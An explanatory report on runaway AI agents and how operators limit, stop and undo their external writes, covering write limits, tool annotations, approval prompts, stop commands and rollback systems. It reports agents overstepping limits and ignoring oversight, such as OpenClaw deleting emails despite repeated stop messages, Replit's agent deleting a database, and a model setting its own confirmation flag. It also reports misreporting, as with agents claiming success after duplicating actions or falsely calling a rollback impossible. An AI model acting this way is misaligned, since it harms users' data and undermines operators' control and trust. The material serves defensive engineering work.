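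One remedy is to run the agent's commands inside a container, an isolated environment that the harness can destroy along with everything running in it. OpenClaw can give each session its own container, and Claude Code can restrict which files and networks its commands may reach. According to the security company Sophos, the operator has to turn on both features.

Destroying the container won't cancel work that the agent has handed to another service. If the agent has scheduled a daily mailing with a mail provider, the provider will keep sending it. An operator who wants to stop everything needs a list of the jobs the agent has scheduled elsewhere, or has to revoke the credentials those jobs use.

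### When the next call looks different

A harness can also look for repetition directly. The simplest method is to save each tool call and refuse one that matches an earlier call exactly. Suppose the agent on ticket 4312 makes these four calls:

| Call | Details | Exact match? | Same tool and ticket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comment on 4312: "Your refund has gone through." | | |
| 2 | Comment on 4312: "Your refund has now gone through." | No | Yes |
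| 3 | Comment on 4312: "Good news! We have issued your refund." | No | Yes |
| 4 | Comment on 4312: "Yes, it should arrive by Friday." | No | Yes |

Exact matching lets all four comments through because their wording differs, although the second and third are duplicates. It would also miss a duplicate whose details included a timestamp or a new random label. Comparing only the tool and the ticket number catches both duplicates, but it also blocks the fourth comment, which answers a question from the customer. A second model could compare the meanings, but it would add some cost and would sometimes be wrong.

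If the harness compares each call only with the one before, it will miss an agent that closes a ticket, reopens it and closes it again. Repeated reads are often correct, as when Ash checked for changed files at growing intervals, so a rule against repeats should treat reads more leniently than writes.

Stopping an agent after repeated failures works well when the failures are visible. The ledger agent that made 15,000 calls had a formatting tool that failed on a corrupted record. If its harness had stopped the run after three failures of the same tool, the damage would probably have been slight. But the harness has to count failures separately for each tool, because if any success resets the count, an agent that alternates between a failing write and a successful lookup can go on indefinitely.

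The agent that sent eleven copies of a notice would have passed this check, because every mailing succeeded. The price-change script would also have passed, since it made a single tool call and reported no errors.

### Counting the writes themselves

A write limit counts external changes separately from turns and tokens. For email, it is useful to count each recipient of a message separately, since a single call may send to 1,000 addresses. A limit per recipient prevents an agent from emailing one person repeatedly, but a limit on the total is also needed to prevent it from emailing every customer once.

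The counter works best outside the agent's process, in a gateway that every request must pass through. PolicyLayer, which sells such a gateway, gives an example rule that caps a session at 500 tool calls of any kind. Reads and writes need separate limits, because 500 lookups may be ordinary research but hardly any task requires an assistant to send 500 emails. If the gateway restarts the count with each session, an agent that starts a new session every half hour can use the full limit 48 times a day.

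A gateway for tool calls won't count the requests if a script sends 10,000 of them directly to the mail provider. To prevent this, the operator can keep the mail password in the gateway, where the agent can't read it, and block other connections to the provider. An idempotency key wouldn't stop the script, because it only blocks repeats of the same request and each of these is separate.

Scoped credentials allow an agent to perform only some operations. *Why Agent Loops Fail in Production* (2026), by the database company Cockroach Labs, recommends a database role that can read, add and update tasks but can't delete them or reach the backups. It mentions an incident in April 2026 in which one agent action deleted a production database and its backups within seconds.

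This role would still let a looping agent add 10,000 tasks or make some destructive writes. In SQL, the language most databases use, an update command without a filter changes every row in the table, so the agent could mark every open task as complete in a single call. A narrower credential could allow changes only to the rows the agent is working on.

### What tool annotations can tell a harness

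To apply different limits to reads and writes, a harness has to know which tools do which. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the server that provides a tool attach four labels called annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes them on its blog:

| Annotation | If true | Assumed if missing | What a harness can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Run it without asking |
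| destructiveHint | It may delete or overwrite things | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call changes nothing more | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside people or systems | True | Distrust what it returns |

By default, the harness should assume that a tool without annotations makes destructive changes that are unsafe to repeat. It could therefore count every call towards its write limit unless the tool is labelled read-only. A missing label would then only make the limit stricter.

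A non-destructive tool can still be unsafe to repeat. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, such a tool makes only additive updates, which can accumulate in a loop. A sample tool from the web framework Nuxt creates a new record on each call and is correctly labeled neither destructive nor idempotent. A harness that runs every non-destructive tool without asking for approval would let a runaway agent keep creating records. The idempotent label is more relevant, but it covers only calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't apply to comments that the model keeps rewording. None of the protocol's four labels specifies a reasonable number of calls.

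All four annotations are hints because the server writes them about itself. A careless programmer may label a tool wrongly, and a malicious server can label a deletion tool read-only. The Model Context Protocol specification *Tools* (2026) therefore requires harnesses to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Even a truthful label doesn't enforce any limit. The specification also tells servers to limit how often clients may call their tools, but it doesn't set a rate.

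In a random sample from the protocol's official registry, 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). Server authors had labelled either all of their tools or none.

Labels also have little influence on what harnesses do. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 popular harnesses (25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents). In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing about how the harness handled an ordinary call. The clearest exception was OpenAI's Codex CLI, which asks the user by default but skips the question for some labelled tools, including those labelled as non-destructive and not reaching outside systems. A tool that creates tickets in a company's internal system could fit that description, so an agent could file the same ticket many times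 without the user being asked.

### Asking a person first

Human approval can catch repeats that a counter misses, because a person may notice that the second email is the same as the first. It also slows the loop. At five seconds per decision, the ledger agent's 15,000 calls would have taken nearly 21 hours instead of less than an hour.

The MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but Yao and colleagues found that 32 of the 41 harnesses, including 16 of the 25 applications, had no approval step by default. They then paired the applications with a sample of destructive tools, meaning those that can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They found that 60.7% of the pairs required no approval from a person. This fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, which they judged from their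 documentation.

Part of the problem is that the server and the harness rely on each other. A server can request the user's confirmation, but only if the harness relays the request. Yao and colleagues describe a database tool that requests confirmation before deleting a whole database, but deletes it without confirmation if the harness can't relay the request. By default, 26 of the 41 harnesses neither relay such requests nor prompt the user themselves, so the tool can delete the database without anyone's approval when connected to any of them.

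A confirmation flag doesn't limit a runaway agent if the model can set it itself, as some tools allow by accepting "confirm=true" in the call. The researchers tested a harmless version of this with a tool that deletes notes. In all five harnesses that ran the test without blocking the call, the model set the flag and the deletion went through.

If every harness asked for approval before using any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, only 5.4% of the combinations with destructive tools would run without approval. But harnesses would also ask in 82.6% of combinations with tools that the researchers' filter had wrongly flagged as dangerous, up from 32.5%. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the prompts. The rule would also not require approval for additive tools labeled non-destructive, including ones that create tickets.

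An approval prompt is useful only if it shows what will happen. Someone who approves "run notify.py" can't tell from those words that the script will send 10,000 emails. A better prompt would come from the mail gateway, which could hold the messages and display "Send 10,000 emails to 100 people?" Cockroach Labs warns that a restart can erase pending approvals if the harness keeps them only in memory, and the task may then stall or resume incorrectly.

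Approval is becoming more important as agents make more changes to outside systems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis in which tools that directly make such changes rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Summer Yue's stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, relied on an approval rule that existed only as an instruction to the model. She asked OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress the agent's record and lost the instruction.

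Willison also describes Yue's screenshot of the chat, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. She later told the agent that it had continued until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

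A stop message in a chat is usually just more text for the model. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains how the program now handles a message that arrives while the agent is working:

1. The model has requested some tool calls, and OpenClaw is carrying them out.
2. The user's message arrives and waits. It doesn't interrupt a call that is already running.
3. When the running calls have finished, OpenClaw adds the message after their results.
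4. The model receives the longer record and chooses its next action.

If the running call is a script that goes through the whole inbox, the script may finish before step 3. At step 4 the model can still output another deletion. Two other OpenClaw modes are slower, because an ordinary message waits until the whole run is over. A fourth mode aborts the run when a message arrives. The mode Yue was using isn't public.

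Killing the process, by contrast, does not involve the model. The operating system ends the harness, and no further tool calls can run without it. The mail provider may still complete a request it has already received. A separate background program would also have to be killed, which may be why Yue ended every process. She might also have been able to stop the agent's access to the email account from her phone by revoking OpenClaw's permission, which would have blocked later deletions even if the agent kept running.

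OpenClaw also recognises certain phrases as commands to stop, without involving the model. It added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list in the days after the incident, according to its release notes. The notes don't mention Yue, but two of the four messages she sent would now work. The phrase has to be the entire message, so "Stop don't do anything" might still go to the model. This rule keeps OpenClaw from treating a task such as "please stop sending the newsletter" as an emergency stop. Replit, a service for building software with an agent, avoids the ambiguity with a separate Stop button.

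Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that the agent tried to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds. The headline of 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* suggests that the agent deleted Yue's whole inbox, but the article describes her scrambling to prevent that. According to CoClaw, no logs of the session are public and OpenClaw's developers have published no analysis of it, so Yue's explanation of the lost instruction also relies on her word.

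Fortune (2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had asked the agent only to suggest deletions, so it could have done the task with credentials that let it read mail but not delete it. Those credentials would have blocked any deletion, whatever happened to the instruction.

### Limits for a support agent

Suppose a shop has an agent that files tickets for its warehouse and emails customers. It handles about 40 requests a day, or five an hour. A typical request takes 12 turns, one ticket and one email, and the hardest has taken 25 turns. Each turn takes 6 seconds and costs $0.03. The shop might begin with these limits:

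| What the shop limits | Setting |
|---|---|
| Turns | 40 per request, including restarts |
| Model spending | $2 per request, checked before each turn |
| Emails to one address | 2 in 24 hours, counted over all requests |
| Emails in total | 20 recipients an hour |
| Tickets | 2 per request |
| Failed writes | 2 in a row with the same tool |
| Credentials | Create tickets and send mail through a gateway; no deleting, no command line |

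If the agent reaches any limit, the harness ends the run and gives a person a list of what the agent has done. Only returning an error to the model would be riskier, because the model might try another method, such as posting a ticket comment that the ticket system forwards to the customer.

Suppose sent mail takes two minutes to appear in the agent's Sent folder, and the agent resends any message it can't find there.

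1. On turn 1 it files the ticket, and on turn 2 it emails the customer.
2. On turn 3 it searches the folder and finds nothing.
3. On turn 4 it sends the email again, which the limit allows.
4. On turn 5 it searches again and finds nothing.
5. On turn 6 it tries to send a third copy. The gateway refuses, and the run ends after 36 seconds.

The customer gets two emails. With only the turn and spending limits, the agent would have sent 11 emails before it found the first one on turn 23. By then it would have spent $0.69, so neither limit would have triggered.

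The other limits matter for different failures:

| Failure | With only the turn and spending limits | With every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resending until the Sent folder updates | 11 emails | 2 emails |
| The ticket system creates each ticket but returns an error, and the agent retries every turn | 40 tickets | 2 tickets |
| A customer's automatic reply starts a new run every minute, and each run sends an answer | 1,440 emails a day | 2 emails |
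| One call addresses an email to 5,000 customers | 5,000 emails | None |

In the third row, only a counter that persists between runs can stop the exchange. In the fourth row, the per-address limit would have no effect because each customer would get just one email, but the gateway counts 5,000 recipients against an hourly limit of 20 and refuses the whole call.

These limits reduce the damage but don't ensure that the agent does the right thing. If it misunderstands its instructions and files two useless tickets for every request, it can still create 80 a day. If the ticket system emails customers on its own, those messages bypass the mail gateway, so the shop would have to switch them off or count them too.

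### When the limits are too low

A limit that is too low can cause the repeated writes it was meant to prevent. If the shop left the turn cap at the Agents SDK's default of 10, a typical request would fail two turns before finishing. The agent might have filed the ticket by then but not yet told the customer. If a supervising program then restarted the request from the beginning, the warehouse would get a second ticket.

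A limit can stop an agent that is working normally, and framework documentation treats this as a common problem. LangChain warns that complex workflows may reach its step limit without being stuck, and the data company Narrative lists a cap that is too low among the reasons its agents' runs end early.

Low write limits hurt customers more directly. Suppose that on an ordinary day six of the shop's 40 customers need a second email, and one of those six needs a third. If the limit is one email per address, a person has to take over six conversations. If it is two, a person takes over only one. At ten minutes per conversation, the lower limit takes up an hour of staff time a day instead of ten minutes, and customers wait longer for answers.

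Frequent false alarms can also lead people to raise a limit much too far. LangChain's example of raising its step limit sets it to 1,000. If an agent normally needs 12 steps per request, that cap would let a loop run for as many steps as more than 80 normal requests. The shop would do better to set each limit a little above the busiest legitimate case in a few weeks of its own records, as it did when it allowed 40 turns for requests that have never needed more than 25.

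## Can the effects be undone afterwards?

Some effects can be undone, but usually only if the operator prepared before the agent ran. The operator can restore a deleted file only if someone saved a copy, and can remove 300 surplus tickets only if they know which ones are surplus.

### What a refund leaves behind

An effect is *reversible* if the operator can put the system back as it was, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file. It is *compensable* if a second action can make up for the first, as a refund makes up for a charge. It is *irreversible* if neither is possible, as with a message that someone has read.

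Compensation doesn't erase the original effect, which is why Li counts a double charge as a duplicate in the LIMBO benchmark even if the agent refunds one charge. The customer may have gone overdrawn or phoned the bank before the refund arrived.

A refund is another write, so it can also go wrong. One LIMBO task is to refund a duplicate charge and keep the original. If the agent refunds the original instead, the customer gets the same amount back, but the agent has changed the wrong record and the invoice may now look unpaid.

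An agent's claims about what can be undone aren't reliable. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back.

### An undo action for every action

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal, in *GoEX*, to build undo into the software that runs an agent. They argue that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it, so an agent could act first and let its user check afterwards. This is safe only if the user can reverse a bad result, or if the agent's permissions keep the worst outcome tolerable.

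For requests to outside services, GoEX pairs each action with one that reverses it. It looks up the reverse action in a table and, if none is listed, has the model write one. It then records whether the reversal worked, so the model should be wrong at most once about each kind of action. After a loop, even one faulty reversal may do serious harm, because the operator may apply it to 300 tickets. The reverse action also needs details. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete a Slack message" doesn't fully reverse "send a Slack message" unless one knows how many messages to delete.

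Databases allow a stronger guarantee through a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database makes permanent together or not at all. GoEX can leave a transaction open until the user accepts the result, though other users may have to wait. It can also save versions of files with Git, a program that tracks changes. GoEX can undo the deletion of an email if it copies the email first, but it can't undo sending one, so it can only restrict what the agent may send. Patil and colleagues describe a design and don't measure how often its reversals work.

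### Sagas

A *saga* is a sequence of steps in which each step has a compensating step. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed it in 1987 for long-running jobs. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to language-model agents, using a trip to Germany as their example. If one booking fails, it works like this:

1. The agent books a flight to Berlin.
2. It books a hotel in Berlin.
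3. It books a train to Cologne.
4. It tries to book a hotel in Cologne, but there are no rooms.
5. The software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight.

If steps *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and *T*<sub>3</sub> succeed but *T*<sub>4</sub> fails, the compensating steps for the first three run in reverse order (*C*<sub>3</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>), because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The traveller ends up with no bookings but may have lost money in cancellation fees.

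The software needs booking numbers and cancellation deadlines to undo bookings, so SagaLLM keeps them in a permanent log outside the model's context. In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested four models on four planning problems, and some of the failures show why such a log helps. In one problem, friends are travelling to a wedding when a traffic alert arrives at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leaving for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that makes this kind of mistake during a clean-up could try to cancel a booking it never made or overlook a real one.

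The tests don't show how well the compensation works, because nobody made or cancelled real bookings and the comparison with SagaLLM uses words such as "always" and "rarely" instead of success rates. Everyone also gets to the wedding on time in the schedule Chang and Geng print for OpenAI's o1, although they write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly.

A saga may not help at all with a runaway agent, because compensation starts when a step fails. An agent that creates 300 tickets may receive 300 confirmations, so a person has to mark the run as failed or a limit has to trigger the compensation. The compensating steps can also time out, and the software then has to check whether each cancellation took effect before retrying it.

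### Holding writes back

The operator has much less to undo if the harness holds writes until someone has checked the whole task. The simplest version is a dry run, in which a service shows what a request would change without changing it. Patil and colleagues suggest that more services offer dry runs, so that a user can approve the changes before they happen.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system of the same name that holds writes it couldn't take back, such as emails, and some that can easily wait, such as changes to local files. It carries out other writes immediately if it can reverse them later. For a trip with a confirmation email, it has four stages:

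1. *Execute.* The agent books the flight, hotel and car immediately, because Atomix can cancel them. When the agent sends the email, Atomix holds it and replies that it is queued.
2. *Seal.* Once every tool call has returned, Atomix closes the list of effects. If another effect turns up later, Atomix aborts.
3. *Check.* Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive.
4. *Commit or abort.* Atomix either releases the email and treats the bookings as final, or discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

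The researchers tested this with messages that should never have gone out because something else had failed.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the messages labelled wrongly | 300 |

The 500 trials covered five reasons to abort, such as a failed tool or a timeout, with 100 trials for each. The saga let messages out for four of the five, so its 80% depends on which reasons were tested and doesn't predict a rate in ordinary use. Two other methods that held messages also sent none. The last row shows a risk for operators, because the protection only works if someone has correctly labelled each tool as reversible or irreversible.

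Atomix had less of an advantage when the aim was only to recover from faults. Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 handle simulated customer service for a shop, with a 30% chance of a fault in each call. The model finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 16 with checkpoints, effectively a tie. With every other method, it finished 7% or fewer cleanly.

Even a perfect gate can't ensure that actions on two outside services either both succeed or both fail. If Atomix releases two held emails and the second fails permanently, the first has still gone out. Atomix then records which effects went out and which failed, and leaves the rest to a person.

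Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if it were the real files, and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. At the end, it checks everything together and either commits or discards it. In tests on 45 simulated workflows that each contained a risky action, an unprotected agent carried out the risky action in all 45. Cordon stopped every one before it took effect, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so other risks might get past it more often.

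Discarding the shadow copy took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no stray changes in 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git took 11 milliseconds but left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git's restore command ignores files Git isn't tracking. Using Cordon slowed the tasks themselves, from an average of 26 seconds to 31 when a person approved every held action.

With an outbox, a person can decide on hundreds of a runaway agent's writes at once. If 300 new tickets are waiting there when the agent reaches its turn limit, a person can discard the surplus before anyone receives a notification. But a person or an automated check has to notice the surplus first. Cordon's tests included a threshold for mass deletions but none for repeated creations.

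Holding writes can also make a loop longer. An agent that checks the Sent folder for its email won't find it while it's still in the outbox, so it may send another. Some tasks also can't wait, such as when the agent needs a customer's answer before it can continue and the harness has to release the question.

### Rewinding the agent

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent go back to an earlier point in its work. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the model's context and the changes to files in its working folder. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files together, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

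With GPT-5.4, this raised success on 82 long engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the increase was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The researchers also gave the agent another chance at 50 failed runs, starting from the same point. It recovered 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

One task shows why rewinding can be better than repairing the damage. The agent had to fix a program for astronomical images while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. Without rewinding, it overwrote the six files and later made new broken ones, but their contents didn't match the originals. With rewinding, it made a similar mistake, returned to the point just before the mistake and kept the fixes it had already finished.

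AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It may therefore return the agent's context to a point before the agent created any tickets, even though the tickets still exist. The experiments suggest that such a mismatch is harmful. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding. If the agent's note doesn't mention the tickets, the agent may well create them again.

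Restarting an agent from a checkpoint can also repeat its side effects. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, keeps the state from before the checkpoint and runs everything after it again, including tool calls. If an agent created 300 tickets and the checkpoint was saved after the hundredth, resuming from it could create 200 duplicates. CrewAI, another framework, skips tasks that the checkpoint records as completed. By default it saves a checkpoint when a task finishes, so writes from a half-finished task could still happen twice.

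### Cleaning up 300 tickets

Suppose a company asks an agent to open one repair ticket for each of 20 faulty machines. Overnight, the agent gets stuck in a loop and opens 15 tickets for each machine, 300 in all, and the ticket system emails the assignee about each one. The 11 employees and one outside repair firm assigned to the tickets each receive 25 emails. By morning, people have added notes to 32 of the tickets, and the repair firm has sent out a technician.

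The company should first end the agent's process and revoke its credentials. Otherwise, an agent that checks whether every machine has a ticket may recreate tickets that the clean-up removes. The company should also save a copy of all 300 tickets and turn off notifications before changing any of them.

The clean-up then needs four kinds of record:

- The log of the agent's writes, with the number of every ticket it created. If the agent also opened 40 legitimate tickets that day, a search for its account name would return 340.
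- The history of each ticket, to show who has worked on it since.
- The mail system's log, to show who received a notification.
- A list of other programs that react to new tickets, such as one that orders parts.

Patil and colleagues suggest that agents send services an identifier for the session or transaction. If every ticket carried the number of the run that created it, one search would find the 300.

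Even if the company knows which tickets the agent created, it still has to work out which ones it can remove, because it wanted 20 of them. The first copy isn't always the best one to keep. Suppose the 32 tickets with notes concern 14 of the machines.

| Tickets | Number | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The copy with the most notes, for each of the 14 machines | 14 | Keep |
| The first copy for each of the other 6 machines | 6 | Keep |
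| Other copies with notes | 18 | A person moves the notes, then closes the ticket |
| Other copies without notes | 262 | Close |

The tickets in the last group are probably safe to delete, but closing them is better because an engineer may have quoted a ticket's number in a purchase order without touching the ticket itself. Closing them also keeps the links in the emails working, and a closed ticket can show which one replaced it.

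The company can't recall emails that people have already read, give back the time they spent on them, or undo the technician's trip, but it can pay the repair firm for the trip.

Suppose the company instead tells an agent to delete duplicates until each machine has one ticket. The agent finds 15 copies for a machine, keeps copy 1 and deletes the rest. It then searches again to check. If the search index is two minutes out of date, as it can be in LIMBO, the search still lists all 15. The agent starts over, but this time it decides to keep copy 2, which no longer exists, and deletes copy 1. If this happens for every machine, the company loses all 300 tickets and everyone's notes. If notifications are still on, the assignees also receive 300 more emails about the deletions.

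In a safer clean-up, a person approves a fixed list of the 262 ticket numbers, and a script goes through it once, reading each ticket directly and skipping any that someone has changed since the list was made. The script should begin with perhaps five tickets so that somebody can check the result. A limit on deletions also helps. In one of Cordon's tests, an agent's clean-up command stayed inside a folder it was allowed to change but would have deleted more files than the policy permitted, so Cordon discarded the deletions before they took effect.

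### Why the log belongs outside the agent

An agent's own account of what it did is a poor basis for a clean-up. In LIMBO, agents usually reported success after they had duplicated something. A long-running agent may also have lost part of its record, and its mistaken beliefs can carry over into the repair.

In an example from Vanlightly, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder. Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt a repair, because it might do more damage.

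A log that the agent can't edit avoids this problem. The gateway that carries out the writes can add one entry before each request and another when the reply arrives. If a request has no recorded reply, the write may or may not have taken effect, and somebody needs to check. If only the agent kept the log, requests from a script that contacted the ticket system directly might not be recorded.

The log should also be kept outside the agent's working folder, as should backups. AgentRewind removes files created after the checkpoint and restores older versions of the rest, so rewinding to a point before the loop would also remove the log's record of it.

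### Telling the people affected

People outside the company often can't tell that a runaway agent has affected them. The repair firm sees 25 tickets from a regular customer and may assume that many things broke overnight. If an agent deletes someone's record, that person may not notice until they need it. The operator may know that its agent ran away but not whom the agent reached. Its log may show 25 emails to the repair firm but not that the firm's software forwarded them to three subcontractors.

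Finding everyone affected can be a large job, even for a company with good records. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data after telling more than 100 organisations about incidents tied to its agents.

A useful notice to the repair firm would list the 25 ticket numbers, mark which ones are still valid and name a person who can answer questions. The firm could then cancel the surplus jobs in its own system, which the company can't do for it. The company should send only one notice per recipient. If it posted an apology on every ticket with notifications on, each assignee would get another 25 emails.
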